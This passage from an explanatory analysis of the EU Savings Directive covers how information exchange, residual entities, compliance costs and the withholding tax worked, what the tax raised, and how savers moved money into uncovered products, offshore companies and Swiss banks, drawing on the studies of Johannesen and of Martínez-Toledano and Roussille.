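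The tax authorities exchanged data in a common file format, based on an OECD standard, over a shared electronic mail channel. The Commission reported that all the exchanges of 2006 and 2007 took place on time and without technical problems. A reporting state could not withhold data on the grounds that it got little in return. A 1977 directive on cooperation between tax authorities had limited exchange to what was reciprocal, but the British government's *Summary notes on the text of the Directive* (2006) point out that this limit did not apply to savings data.

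### Residual entities

The procedure was weakest for bodies that were neither individuals nor companies. Suppose the man in Cologne and nine friends form an investment club, which earns €6,000 in interest on an account in Strasbourg. Under the basic rule the bank would report nobody, because it has not paid an individual. Article 4(2) therefore made such a body, known as a residual entity, a paying agent when it received the interest. The French bank had to report the club's name, its address and the €6,000 to the French authority, which passed the report to Germany. If one of the ten members lived in Belgium, the club had to report her €600 share to the German authority, which passed that report to Belgium.

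A body was exempt from this duty if it produced official evidence that it was a legal person or a UCITS, or that "its profits are taxed under the general arrangements for business taxation". Certain Finnish and Swedish partnerships were residual entities although they were legal persons. The taxation condition caused most of the problems because it does not specify who must pay the tax or at what rate.

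Many partnerships pay no tax themselves, because each partner pays tax on a share of the profit. In the European Commission's 2011 survey, five states, including Britain and Luxembourg, accepted that the profits of such a partnership were taxed, even without proof that the partners had paid. Fourteen others, including France and Spain, required the partnership to pay tax in its own right. A bank in Paris therefore had to report interest it paid to such a partnership in another member state, but a bank in London did not.

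Eleven states also accepted a body as taxed even if its tax rate was zero or very low. Six of them (France, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland and Slovakia) also took the strict view that the body itself had to be the taxpayer. They therefore exempted a body that owed tax at 0 per cent, but not a partnership whose partners paid tax in full. If the test was meant to spare bodies whose income some state was already taxing, these six countries did close to the opposite.

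Banks had to make these judgements about bodies in other countries, but nineteen states gave them no list of residual entities. Greece, Spain, France and Italy had lists, but these covered only bodies on their own territory, so they did not help a French bank with a German client.

Trusts, in which a trustee holds property for other people, added to the confusion because most member states' laws did not provide for them. Bulgaria, Hungary and Italy treated trusts as residual entities. Sixteen other states treated the trustee as the beneficial owner if nobody yet had a right to the income. In Britain, the bank reported nobody if an individual trustee showed that he was acting for such a trust.

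Some banks asked the EU to abandon the rule. The Commission admitted that the rule had imposed costs without producing all the results governments expected, but wanted to keep it because savers could otherwise have put the bodies it covered between themselves and the bank. In May 2008 the Commission suggested listing those bodies (Agence Europe, *Commission suggests ways to remedy failings in implementing rules on savings taxation*, 2008).

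### What the procedure cost

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document presenting an evaluation for the second review* (2012) reports the consultancy Deloitte's estimate of what banks and other paying agents spent on compliance. In the reporting states, they spent about €114 million a year on identifying customers and reporting their interest, or 1.2 per cent of the amounts reported. The Commission advised caution because few paying agents had taken part. Most of those that did said they already had the necessary information because of anti-money-laundering rules, other national laws or their own business practice. The most burdensome tasks were understanding the rules and training staff, and fund sales were especially hard to classify. Paying agents with few foreign customers had higher costs, mainly because they had automated less.

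The 1.2 per cent figure makes the directive look cheaper than it was, because the amounts reported include full sale prices. Interest and fund distributions alone came to roughly €2.5 billion in the reporting states in 2009 (with Ireland's figure taken from 2008), and €114 million is nearly 5 per cent of that. This still seems modest compared with the tax due on that income, which would be more than €600 million at an illustrative rate of 25 per cent, although honest savers would have paid part of it anyway.

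The estimate leaves out the tax authorities' costs, which most member states had not analysed. It also leaves out the cost of applying the rule on residual entities, because most of the paying agents in the study said all their clients were individuals. None of the agents that had to apply the rule said they would have collected the information if the directive had not required it.

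## The withholding tax for states that would not report

Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg applied the directive from the same day as the other member states, but their banks deducted tax from interest instead of reporting it. The reporting states had accepted this exception to get a unanimous vote. Articles 10 to 14 contain the rules, and the savings agreements extended most of them to Switzerland and the other participants that chose to withhold. While the exception lasted, Article 10 also lowered the directive's aim from taxing interest under the laws of the saver's home state to "minimum effective taxation".

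### What the bank deducted

Suppose a dentist living in Germany keeps €100,000 in a Luxembourg bank at 3 per cent and earns €3,000 a year in interest. If Germany taxes interest at 40 per cent, he owes €1,200. Under Article 11, Luxembourg withheld 15 per cent of the interest at first, 20 per cent after three years and 35 per cent after six. It kept a quarter of the revenue and had to send Germany the rest within six months of the end of its own tax year.

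| Period | Rate | Tax deducted | Sent to Germany | Kept by Luxembourg | Shortfall against €1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2005 to June 2008 | 15% | €450 | €337.50 | €112.50 | €750 |
| July 2008 to June 2011 | 20% | €600 | €450 | €150 | €600 |
| From July 2011 | 35% | €1,050 | €787.50 | €262.50 | €150 |

The last column compares the German tax with what the dentist pays, not with what Germany receives. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the Tax Package* (2003), ministers planned to raise the withholding rate to 35 per cent in January 2010. But the directive counted the years from its own start, so when it started eighteen months late, the top rate was delayed too.

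If a saver bought a bond partway through its life, the bank withheld tax only on the interest that had built up since the purchase. If the bank did not know the purchase date, it assumed the saver had held the bond since its issue, unless he could prove otherwise.

A withholding state could make a bank deduct tax straight away from payments to an investment club or other residual entity, unless the entity agreed to a report. The bank did not know where the members lived, so the state divided the money among the other member states in the same proportions as its ordinary transfers. If Germany received 40 per cent of those transfers, it also received 40 per cent of the clubs' tax, even if all the members lived in Sweden. Some money went to the wrong treasury, but the method did not rely on clubs to report their own members.

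### How savers could avoid the deduction

The dentist could avoid the deduction if he gave up his anonymity. Article 13 required each withholding state to offer at least one of two procedures. Under the first, he could authorise the bank to report his interest. The authorisation covered all the interest that bank paid him, so he could not disclose one account there and hide another, although he could still hide one at a different bank. Under the second, he needed a certificate from his German tax office, which had to issue it within two months. The certificate was valid for up to three years and named the bank and the account, but it did not show the interest.

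Luxembourg offered both voluntary reporting and certificates. Austria had no provision for voluntary reporting, according to the European Commission, so a client there needed a certificate to avoid the withholding tax. Some tax authorities told the Commission that they had issued few certificates, and most did not use them to assess tax. In 2008 the Commission proposed to stop withholding states from offering only the certificate.

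The dentist could also let the bank deduct the tax and declare the interest himself. Article 14 required Germany to credit him with the full deduction and repay any excess over the tax he owed, although Germany had received only three-quarters of the money. With withholding at 35 per cent, he would owe €1,200 in German tax, subtract a credit of €1,050 and pay €150. Germany would have its €787.50 share of the deduction plus his €150, or €937.50 in total. At 15 per cent it would have had €1,087.50, so as the withholding rate rose, governments collected less from savers who declared their interest this way.

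The loss was greatest where the home tax was low. Estonia and Lithuania told the Commission that they did not tax interest at all. On the wording of Article 14, Estonia would have received €787.50 from Luxembourg for a resident with the dentist's account, and would then have had to repay that resident €1,050.

### The evader's calculation

Gurría's estimate, based on how many savers with Swiss accounts chose withholding, suggested that a large share of them were hiding income. The amounts of interest also suggest this. Switzerland passed on €298.2 million for 2007, so its banks must have deducted about €398 million, which at 15 per cent implies about €2.65 billion of taxed interest. Swiss clients authorised reports on €501 million of payments that year, about a sixth of the two amounts combined.

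If the dentist did not declare the interest, he gained €750 a year at the 15 per cent rate. At 35 per cent he gained only €150, or 0.15 per cent of his deposit, which higher bank fees could easily have cancelled out. By then, someone with no hidden account had little reason to open one, at least for an ordinary deposit.

People who already had hidden accounts were harder to persuade to declare them. Suppose the dentist had left €3,000 off his tax return in each of the ten years before the directive applied. If he came forward, he would owe €12,000 in back taxes. An assumed penalty of half that amount would bring the bill to €18,000, before any late-payment interest. If the €100,000 was itself undeclared income from his practice, he would owe another €40,000 in tax at the same rate. The withholding tax applied only to the interest, so it recovered none of that €40,000.

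Even a withholding rate above the home rate might not have persuaded him. If we ignore the chance of discovery, he benefits from coming forward only if

n × (w − t) × I > B

where n is the number of years he expects to keep the account, w is the withholding rate, t is the home tax rate, I is the yearly interest and B is the bill for the past. If Germany taxed interest at 25 per cent, he would pay €300 a year more under withholding at 35 per cent than by declaring. But ten years of back taxes and the same penalty would cost €11,250, which would take more than 37 years to recover. At a home rate of 40 per cent, he would never recover the cost.

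Under automatic exchange, the German office receives his name, and he may have to pay B whether or not he comes forward. Withholding alone could not create that risk, however high the rate. To get evaders to come forward under withholding, a home government would have had to reduce B, for example by cutting penalties.

### Reports in one direction

The three withholding states received reports from the others but sent none themselves, except those that savers had authorised. For example, Germany told Austria about money that a Vienna resident kept in Munich, but when a Munich resident kept money in Vienna, Austria sent Germany a payment without naming the saver.

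Austria used the data and was one of the few countries to give the Commission statistics on tax audits prompted by the directive's reports. It also received 14.5 million francs for 2012 as its share of the tax on its residents' Swiss accounts, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's statement *Taxes retained on behalf of the EU in 2012* (2013).

The reporting states received no payment for collecting and sending data, but Luxembourg kept about €58 million in tax for 2008. It would lose that income, and probably some of its clients, if it started reporting. The other states could not pressure it by holding back their own reports, because Article 10 entitled Luxembourg to receive them throughout the exception.

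### What the tax raised

The Commission's figures for the revenue shared with savers' home states, in millions of euros, are as follows.

| Source | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 255.9 | 348.9 | 265.6 |
| Luxembourg | 124.6 | 174.7 | 123.0 |
| Austria | 44.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 |
| Belgium | 19.6 | no figure | no figure |
| Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino | 39.0 | 45.5 (without Monaco) | 35.1 (without Monaco) |
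| Dependent and associated territories | 69.4 | 64.8 | 22.7 |
| Total | 552.8 | 700.9 | 495.9 |

These amounts are the 75 per cent that the withholding states passed on. The banks had therefore deducted about a third more than this, or about €935 million for 2008. Switzerland and Luxembourg together supplied 69 per cent of the shared revenue in 2006 and 78 per cent in 2009. Germany received 41.5 per cent of the 2009 shared revenue and Italy 29 per cent. Between July 2005 and the end of 2009, the home states received at least €2.56 billion.

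The increase to 2008 partly reflects higher interest rates and the first six months of the 20 per cent tax. In 2009 revenue fell by 29 per cent, although the higher tax rate applied for the whole year. The Commission thought falling interest rates were probably part of the reason, but the tax base had also shrunk since 2006. Excluding Belgium and Monaco, the payments imply that taxed interest fell from about €4.6 billion in 2006 to €3.3 billion in 2009. Average rates on euro household deposits were higher in 2009 (2.84 per cent) than in 2006 (2.54 per cent), so euro interest rates alone do not explain the fall. The 2006 base was already missing money that had moved earlier, since Johannesen found a sharp fall in EU residents' Swiss deposits around the directive's start.

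Later Swiss figures show the same pattern. Swiss banks retained 653 million francs for 2007, when the rate was 15 per cent (Swissinfo's *EU withholding tax proceeds grow* (2008)), but only 615 million for 2012, the first full year at 35 per cent. The taxed interest had fallen from about 4.4 billion francs to 1.8 billion. Lower interest rates must explain some of this decline, but a government that expected revenue to rise in line with the tax rate would have been wrong.

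### An exception without an end date

Under Article 10(2), as ministers had agreed in January 2003, the exception would end only when the five neighbouring countries and the United States were committed to exchanging information on request. The five needed agreements with the EU in force and had to keep levying the withholding tax. For the United States, the Council only had to agree unanimously that the country was committed. Once these conditions were met, the withholding states did not have to start reporting until the end of the next full fiscal year.

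Ministers dropped the exception's seven-year limit in January 2003. Counted from July 2005, that limit would have ended the exception in mid-2012. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive to ensure effective taxation of savings income* (2001) had justified the seven years as time for the three states to adapt their laws, and a committee of the European Parliament had wanted the switch to reporting to follow automatically. The preamble to the final directive instead justified the exception as a way to avoid "differences in treatment" between the three and the five neighbouring countries. That reason could still apply after the three had adapted their laws, because they could not make Switzerland change its own.

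Luxembourg and Austria also had good reason to keep the condition from being met. Their banks would then have had to report every saver the directive covered, while Switzerland would only have had to answer requests about particular taxpayers and, under the January 2003 terms, would have kept its 35 per cent tax as well. A saver who wanted to stay hidden would have been better off banking in Switzerland. Either country could block this outcome, because the EU had to approve both the agreements and the finding about the United States unanimously.

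In 2009, when Switzerland and other havens accepted the OECD standard for exchange on request, the condition began to look achievable. Agence Europe's *Ambitious political agreement hoped for by "Autumn 2000" on revision of taxation* (2009) described how an EU agreement with Liechtenstein could become the precedent for the other four countries and so end the exception. Treaties between individual member states and these countries did not count toward the condition. By October, Luxembourg was holding up the Liechtenstein agreement and the Commission's mandates to negotiate the others, according to Agence Europe (2009). Luxembourg, with Austria's support, insisted that all the EU's pending measures on tax cooperation form a single package.

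The European Parliament had voted that April for the exception to end by July 2014 (Tax Research UK's *The European Parliament makes its opinion on tax havens clear* (2009)), but it could only give an opinion on tax laws. The two governments were still refusing a mandate in May 2012. Agence Europe's *Savings tax deadlock* (2012) reported that Austria's finance minister, Maria Fekter, said her country could not agree to give up bank secrecy. Algirdas Šemeta, the commissioner for taxation, called the two governments' attitude "totally unjustifiable" because it kept the other 25 states from collecting more tax on money held outside the EU. He also assured them that nobody could sign an agreement without their consent. He was right, so nobody could use the condition to end the exception against their will.

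Luxembourg and Austria reasonably feared losing deposits to Switzerland, but ministers made a mistake in giving them control over the event that would end their own exception. Ministers could instead have let the exception expire after seven years unless the Council voted unanimously to extend it. Any reporting state could then have blocked an extension, and Luxembourg and Austria would have had reason to persuade Switzerland to change. They might have rejected such a clause in 2003, although both had accepted a seven-year limit in principle in 2000.

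Article 10(3) also let a withholding state switch to reporting whenever it chose. Belgium did so in 2010 and Luxembourg in 2015, without waiting for the condition to be met. The Luxembourg Government's *Introducing Automatic Exchange of Information in Luxembourg* (2013) attributed its decision to outside developments, including FATCA, an American law that makes foreign banks report the accounts of US taxpayers.

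### Revenue from evaders, or a price for secrecy

In the same document, the Luxembourg government still called the withholding tax "a most effective instrument to guarantee effective taxation and client privacy". This defence has some merit, because a report brings in no money unless the home office uses it to collect tax, or the saver declares the interest because he expects it to. If Germany's report on the dentist leads to payment with probability p, it is worth on average p × €1,200 in tax on that year's interest. Withholding at 15 per cent brings in €337.50 for certain, so reporting raises more only if p is above 28 per cent. If the withholding rate is 35 per cent, p has to be above 66 per cent.

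Not every tax office could rely on that. Member states told the Commission that the share of data too poor to use varied widely. But the comparison also leaves out back taxes and any tax due on the capital, which a report can help a government recover, unlike a withholding tax.

The withholding tax is easiest to defend in Switzerland's case. The EU had no means of making Swiss banks report in 2005, so the realistic alternative was to collect nothing from savers who hid their accounts there. The tax is harder to defend for Luxembourg and Austria, which had agreed in 2000 to report after a fixed period.

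Critics objected that withholding let people legally keep their accounts secret by paying a tax. Eurodad, a European campaign network, made this objection to a separate agreement under which Switzerland would tax Germans' hidden accounts. In *Swiss-German tax treaty undermines prospects for European tax cooperation* (2011), posted by Tax Research UK, Eurodad accepted that Germany would recover some revenue but warned that the agreement would protect Swiss bank secrecy and make automatic exchange less likely. The agreement later failed, and Luxembourg cited that failure as another reason for switching to reporting.

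Much of the objection also applies to the directive. The dentist was still breaking German law, because Article 11 left Germany free to tax the interest in full. But his bank could lawfully keep his name from the German authorities, and Luxembourg earned tax on his account for as long as he kept it there. Raising the rate from 20 to 35 per cent made hiding less attractive to savers, but it also made each remaining account more profitable for the state where it was held. Luxembourg's share of the tax on the dentist's €3,000 of interest rose from €150 to €262.50.

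Swiss figures suggest that many savers valued secrecy more than the tax saving, and were willing to pay 35 per cent to stay anonymous until anonymity was about to end. In 2012, when the rate was 35 per cent, clients chose to disclose their interest in about 61,000 declarations. In 2016 the rate was the same, but Switzerland had agreed to replace the system with automatic exchange from January 2017. Declarations rose to about 350,000 that year, and the tax retained fell to 74.8 million francs (Federal Department of Finance, *Taxes retained on behalf of the EU in 2016*, 2017). Low interest rates also reduced the revenue, but they do not explain the almost sixfold rise in declarations.

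## Savings moved into products the directive did not cover

A saver could escape the directive while keeping the same bank and her name on the account by exchanging her deposit or bonds for something whose return was not legally interest. If the woman in Lyon exchanged her €100,000 Zurich deposit for shares, the bank stopped deducting €600 a year in withholding tax and did not report her dividends to anyone. French law still taxed the dividends, so a saver who declared all her income gained nothing from the exchange.

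### Five products outside the definition

Article 6, as adopted by the Council of the European Union, counted even a loan that gave the lender part of the borrower's profits as a debt claim. Shares were not debt claims, because a company never has to repay its shareholders, so dividends and gains on shares did not count as interest. But shares can lose a third of their value in a year, so a cautious saver might have preferred to pay the tax.

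Structured products with guaranteed capital avoided most of that risk. Their return follows a formula tied to, for example, a share index. Suppose the Zurich bank takes the €100,000 for five years, promises to repay at least that much, and adds a gain if the index rises. At 4 per cent interest, the bank needs to set aside only about €82,200 to have €100,000 after five years. It can spend the other €17,800, less its fee, on an option, a contract that pays out if the index rises. In effect, the saver has spent her interest on the option. Article 6 covered "interest paid or credited to an account", and a gain that depended on a share index did not obviously fit those words. Sixteen member states told the European Commission that they could look past a product's legal form or act against abuse when they applied the directive. None had a list of products they would treat as interest.

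The directive's preamble explicitly kept "pension and insurance benefits" out of scope, including those from life insurance. The saver could pay her €100,000 to an insurer for a unit-linked policy, whose value follows a set of investment funds. The insurer then owned the funds and received any interest from them, and the directive did not cover interest paid to companies. When she cashed in the policy, the payout was an insurance benefit and so also fell outside the directive, even if the funds had held only bonds.

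Savers could avoid being reported by using either of two kinds of investment fund. The first kept its debt claims just below the 40 per cent threshold that applied until 2011. The second was set up as a company inside the EU but not authorised as a UCITS. Article 6 did not list this kind of fund, so it could invest entirely in bonds without its investors appearing in any report.

The closest substitutes were grandfathered bonds, the issues from before March 2001 that ministers had exempted. They paid interest like other bonds, but Article 15 provided that they "shall not be considered as debt claims". A saver could sell a German government bond from 2002 and buy an older one that matured at about the same time. The borrower and currency would be the same, the risk would be almost the same, and no tax would be deducted from the interest.

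### Portfolios in Swiss banks

Martínez-Toledano and Roussille (2024), in *Tax Evasion and the “Swiss Cheese” Regulation*, looked for such shifts into uncovered products in monthly Swiss National Bank figures by comparing foreign customers of Swiss banks with Swiss customers. Switzerland's agreement with the EU did not affect Swiss residents, so their portfolios show roughly what the foreigners would have held without it. The comparison covers only securities issued outside Switzerland, which made up about 70 per cent of the foreigners' holdings, because interest on Swiss securities was already subject to the older 35 per cent tax.

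From 1999 to 2004, both groups held about half of these securities in interest-bearing forms. The two shares moved together during those years and diverged afterward.

| Share of foreign securities that yield interest | October 2004 | July 2005 | December 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers | 47% | 38% | 26% |
| Swiss customers | about 49% | roughly unchanged | 42% |

The foreigners' share began to fall when Switzerland signed the agreement in October 2004, nine months before anyone had to pay the tax. The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher foreign share, 30 per cent two years after the start, against the same 42 per cent for the Swiss. From 2008 the foreign and Swiss shares moved in parallel again. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille take this as a sign that the directive caused the gap, since a lasting change in foreigners' tastes would have kept widening it. It also means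 that raising the tax rate to 20 and then 35 per cent caused little further switching, presumably because the customers willing to switch had already done so.

The foreign customers include people from outside the EU, who did not pay the tax. To separate them out, Martínez-Toledano and Roussille assume that EU residents owned 56 per cent of the foreign money and that the other foreigners' portfolios changed only as the Swiss ones did. Under these assumptions, only 17 per cent of EU residents' securities paid interest by 2007 (the detailed results give 16 per cent).

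That estimate depends heavily on the interest-yielding share assumed for the other foreigners. If that share was actually 10 points lower, the figure for EU residents must be about 8 points higher (10 × 0.44 ÷ 0.56), or 25 per cent instead of 17. If the other foreigners had changed their portfolios as much as EU residents did, both groups would have been at 30 per cent, and the directive would be a poor explanation for the change.

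The assumption is reasonable for the first nine months. People outside the EU had no tax reason to sell bonds in October 2004, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had started then. Their share of Swiss fiduciary deposits, for which the Swiss National Bank does publish the owners' countries, also barely changed in 2005. The assumption is weaker for the next two and a half years, when share prices were rising. New customers from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were among the larger sources of fiduciary money, may have bought shares for reasons unrelated to the directive. The 17 per cent is therefore best read as the low end of a range.

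The proportion of interest-yielding securities in foreigners' portfolios could also have fallen because savers with bonds took them out of Switzerland while savers with shares stayed. To lower it from 47 to 38 per cent in this way, customers would have had to remove almost a third of all their interest-yielding securities in nine months and leave everything else. Johannesen's figures on deposits show that some savers did leave. But the Commission found that as foreign private customers' bond holdings in Swiss banks shrank, their holdings of shares, and especially of investment funds, grew until the financial crisis. Rising prices contributed to that growth, but it fits a switch between products better than a mass departure.

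However, the Commission's figures raise a question about timing. The value of bonds that foreign private customers held in Swiss banks began to fall in 2002. Between 2001 and 2010 it fell by 52 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for Swiss private customers. One likely reason the fall began earlier is that this series counts only accounts in individuals' own names. Institutional customers' bond holdings rose as private ones fell, so some of the bonds probably stayed at the same banks under a company's name.

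Savers could also benefit from the narrow definition without changing their investments. In January 2005, only 45 per cent of all foreign wealth in Swiss banks was in interest-yielding securities, so the withholding tax would have missed more than half of the money.

### The missing premium on exempt bonds

If savers were eager to avoid the tax and had few ways to do it, they should have bid up the price of the exempt bonds. A higher price means a lower yield, the yearly return to someone who buys the bond and holds it until it matures. Klautke and Weichenrieder (2008), in *Interest Income Tax Evasion, the EU Savings Directive, and Capital Market Effects*, tested this. An evader who pays the withholding tax on one bond and not on another finds them equally attractive when

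exempt yield = (1 − t) × taxable yield

where t is the withholding rate. At 15 per cent, a taxable bond yielding 4 per cent leaves the evader with 3.4 per cent, so an exempt bond is the better choice if it yields anything more than that.

Klautke and Weichenrieder started with 6,013 securities that customers of German savings banks could buy in mid-2007, including 1,006 exempt bonds in euros. They matched exempt bonds with taxable ones from the same issuer, in the same currency and maturing within a year of each other. They then followed the yields of the resulting 70 pairs each quarter from 2001 to 2007.

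The taxable bonds yielded 3.66 per cent on average. If evaders had set the prices, the exempt bonds could have yielded as little as 3.11 per cent. They yielded 3.70 per cent, slightly more than the taxable ones, and the gap was about the same after July 2005 as over the whole period. Klautke and Weichenrieder also found no effect where the exempt issue was small compared with the matching taxable bond, even though a few buyers could have moved its price more easily.

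This suggests that evaders had other inexpensive ways to escape the tax. Someone who can avoid it by buying a life insurance policy or a suitable fund has no reason to overpay for an exempt old bond. Hemmelgarn and Nicodème, two Commission economists, write that the exemption did not affect yields because there were so many other loopholes.

Klautke and Weichenrieder draw a more careful conclusion, because they count the exempt bonds among the many ways to avoid the tax. Pension funds and other institutions held many of these bonds and were indifferent to the exemption, since the directive covered only individuals. An institution could sell an exempt bond to an evader at the ordinary price and buy an equivalent taxable bond without losing anything. As long as institutions had enough exempt bonds to sell, no premium would appear, even if evaders had no other product to use. The result therefore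 shows that avoiding the tax was cheap, at least while the rate was 15 per cent, but not which product savers chose. Savers could not have relied on the exempt bonds for long, though, because the bonds were maturing and most would lose their exemption at the end of 2010.

### Growth in the wider markets

In its 2012 review, the European Commission looked for the same shift across European markets and found €767.3 billion outstanding in structured retail products. Sales of new products grew by more than 30 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, and those that guaranteed at least the full capital made up 60 to 70 per cent of new products by value. Products linked to interest rates, which most resembled ordinary bonds, grew from about 3 per cent of new products in 2001 to almost 30 per cent in 2007.

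Little of this growth can be traced to the directive. It began years before 2005, and the database does not distinguish a German who bought a product in Munich from one who bought it in Luxembourg. Euro-area households' deposits in other member states peaked at about €247 billion in October 2008, so most of the €767.3 billion must have come from elsewhere. The Commission also cites a 2007 report in which the Euro Debt Market Association, a trade body, attributed the growth to low interest rates and demand for capital protection and noted that few of the sales were cross-border.

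The figures for funds are similar. Bond funds fell from 31 per cent of the money in UCITS in 2002 to 23 per cent in 2010, but they had already fallen to 27 per cent by 2004. Their value rose from €958 billion to €1,256 billion over the period, but their share fell because equity funds almost doubled in value. Funds outside the UCITS rules grew from 22 to 25 per cent of all fund assets, but most of their growth was in funds reserved for institutions.

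The Commission's weakest evidence for widening the directive was the growth in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset. They rose from 1 per cent of EU households' financial assets in 1999 to 18 per cent in 2009. Most of this increase came from a change in the statistics. Britain began recording these holdings in 2006, after changing its survey methods, and the Commission's own staff paper shows that British households accounted for €5,878 billion of the €6,927 billion total. The British contracts were also largely interest rate swaps, which savers were unlikely to use as a substitute for deposits.

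Household income data, however, showed "no evident shift" towards income outside the directive, according to the Commission, and interest rose from 25 per cent of households' property income in 2005 to 30 per cent in 2008. But these data could not have revealed the shift even if it had been complete. They combine domestic and cross-border income, and only about 3.5 per cent of euro-area households' deposits were in other member states. If the same proportion of interest came from other member states, and those savers had given up all of it, the 25 per cent would have fallen by less than one percentage point. It rose by more than two points between 2006 and 2007 alone. The statistics also rely partly on tax records and surveys, which probably miss interest that people were hiding.

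Life insurance in Andorra is one clear case. An International Monetary Fund report, which the Commission quotes, found that premiums there rose about thirtyfold, from €61 million in 2004 to €1.8 billion in 2005, the year Andorra began to withhold tax. The report attributed the increase to EU customers of Andorran banks buying policies from insurers that those banks controlled.

The larger insurance centres show no such break. Insurers in Luxembourg and Ireland collected €11.5 billion in premiums from other European countries in 2003 and €30.3 billion in 2007, but the fastest growth, 43 per cent, came in 2004. Some buyers may have been preparing for the directive, which ministers had adopted in June 2003. Others wanted the policies for unrelated reasons, and the totals do not show how many buyers were in each group.

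There is therefore strong evidence of substitution in Switzerland and Andorra, where the change was sudden and coincided with the new tax. In Swiss banks, the share of foreigners' holdings that yielded interest fell by 21 percentage points between October 2004 and December 2007, while the share for Swiss customers fell by about 7. By that comparison, ordinary market movements explain a third of the fall, and the directive explains most of the rest, after allowing for customers who left. Across the EU, growth that was already under way accounts for most of what the Commission found, and its data cannot be used to measure how much substitution also took place.

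The directive's reports were not enough to settle the question either, because banks reported interest and not balances. If the man in Cologne used his Strasbourg deposit to buy shares at the same bank, the German tax office saw that his €6,000 of yearly interest had stopped. Unless it asked him, it could not tell whether he had bought shares, moved the money to Singapore or spent it.

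## Accounts moved to companies and to countries outside the directive

A saver could keep an ordinary interest-bearing deposit and escape the directive by changing the account's legal owner or its location. The woman in Lyon could transfer her Zurich account to a company, because the rules covered only interest paid to individuals, or move the money to a bank in Singapore, where the rules did not apply. Either way, she kept earning interest that no bank had to tax under the directive or report to France.

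### A company as the account holder

Martínez-Toledano and Roussille give the example of a French saver who sets up a company in Panama and makes it the owner of a Swiss account. If the woman in Lyon did this, she could keep the same deposit and adviser, but her bank would pay the €4,000 of yearly interest to a Panamanian company rather than to an individual living in the EU. The rule on residual entities would not apply either, because the company was a legal person based outside the EU.

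Wealthy people already used such companies to add a layer of secrecy. According to Johannesen, offshore banks usually dealt directly with the firms that set the companies up, so the client had little to arrange. Panama suited this purpose especially well because in 2005 its law prohibited disclosing who owned a company, and its government had no power to obtain the owner's name for another country.

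The savings agreements made the companies useful for avoiding tax as well. A company costs roughly the same to run whatever the size of the account, so for this purpose it is worth having only if

deposit > c / (w × r)

where c is the company's yearly cost, w is the withholding rate and r is the interest rate. With an assumed cost of €1,200 a year and interest at 4 per cent, the deposit had to exceed €200,000 while the withholding rate was 15 per cent. The woman in Lyon would have lost money by using a company in 2005. At 35 per cent the threshold was about €86,000, and she would have gained €200 a year. Moving the money to a country without a savings agreement had no such yearly cost, which made it the cheaper choice for smaller accounts.

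### Swiss deposits before and after July 2005

Johannesen measured how much EU residents' deposits in Swiss banks fell when the tax began. He used unpublished quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The figures are for pairs of countries, such as German residents' deposits in Swiss banks, and run from the end of 1995 to March 2008. They include ordinary and fiduciary deposits, but not deposits by other banks or the bonds and shares that banks hold for customers.

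Total foreign deposits in Swiss banks grew faster after July 2005 than before, so the total alone would suggest that the tax had no effect. Johannesen therefore compared EU residents, who faced the tax, with other foreigners, who did not. Suppose each group had €100 million before the tax, and afterwards the EU residents had €70 million and the others €110 million. The estimated effect is 70 ÷ 110 − 1, or −36 per cent, because the comparison assumes that the EU residents' deposits would also have grown to €110 million without the tax. With many countries and quarters, the calculation becomes

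log D(s,t) = a(s) + b(t) + β × EU(s) × After(t) + controls

where D(s,t) is the amount that residents of country s hold in Swiss banks at the end of quarter t. The term a(s) removes lasting differences between countries, such as distance from Switzerland, and b(t) removes changes that affect all countries alike, such as Swiss interest rates. EU(s) is 1 for the fifteen older member states and 0 for other countries, and After(t) is 1 from the quarter that ended in September 2005. The estimated effect is e^β − 1, so a β of −0.445 means a fall of 36 per cent.

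He left out owners in offshore centres because EU savers who moved their accounts to Panamanian companies would have increased the comparison group's deposits. He also left out the twelve countries that joined the EU between 2004 and 2007. They adopted several other agreements with Switzerland at almost the same time, including one on free movement of capital.

His estimates for each quarter imply the following average paths, with December 2004 set at 100. Large and small countries count equally.

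| End of | EU residents | Other foreigners | EU residents relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2005 | 96 | 99 | −3% |
| June 2005 | 83 | 101 | −18% |
| September 2005 | 71 | 105 | −32% |
| December 2005 | 71 | 108 | −34% |
| December 2006 | 84 | 141 | −41% |
| December 2007 | 105 | 169 | −38% |

The two groups had followed similar paths since 1995, and most of the gap opened between April and September 2005. Savers who planned to move a deposit had no tax reason to do it earlier, because interest paid before 1 July was free of the new tax. Johannesen notes that the quarterly figures would even fit all the withdrawals happening on 30 June and 1 July. EU residents' deposits later grew again and by the end of 2007 were slightly above their 2004 level. The tax seems to have caused one large loss of deposits and little further loss after that.

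The main calculations cover 2003 to 2007. The estimated fall ranges from 25 to 36 per cent across twelve versions with different control variables, comparison countries and statistical methods. Versions that allow for early and gradual reactions give a lasting fall of 30 to 39 per cent, of which 10 to 19 percentage points had occurred by the end of June. Johannesen summarises these results as a fall of 30 to 40 per cent.

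He found that deposits in euros, dollars and pounds each fell by 26 to 39 per cent. This suggests that the overall drop was not just the result of a weaker euro, which could have lowered the BIS's dollar figures if EU residents held more of their money in euros. Deposits in Swiss francs fell by only 6 to 18 per cent, perhaps because they earned so little interest that there was hardly any tax to avoid.

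The figures do not separate households from firms. Since neither firms nor savers who declared their interest had to pay the tax, the fall must have come mostly from people who were hiding money. Johannesen gives an example in which such people owned half of the deposits, though their true share is unknown. In that case, a fall of 30 to 40 per cent in the total would mean that 60 to 80 per cent of the undeclared money had gone in response to a 15 per cent tax on interest. Some people may also have moved hidden accounts into Switzerland from countries that had begun to report, which would have concealed part of the outflow.

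Deposits in Luxembourg, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man fell less. One statistical method gives a fall of 16 to 31 per cent. The other gives about 25 per cent in its simplest form. When it allows for other influences and for a different growth trend in EU residents' deposits, the estimate drops to 7 or 8 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Johannesen suggests that investment funds owned more of the deposits in these centres and households owned less. That is plausible, since all four have large fund industries, but the figures combine all non-bank owners, so they cannot confirm it.

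### Deposits in Macao and Panama

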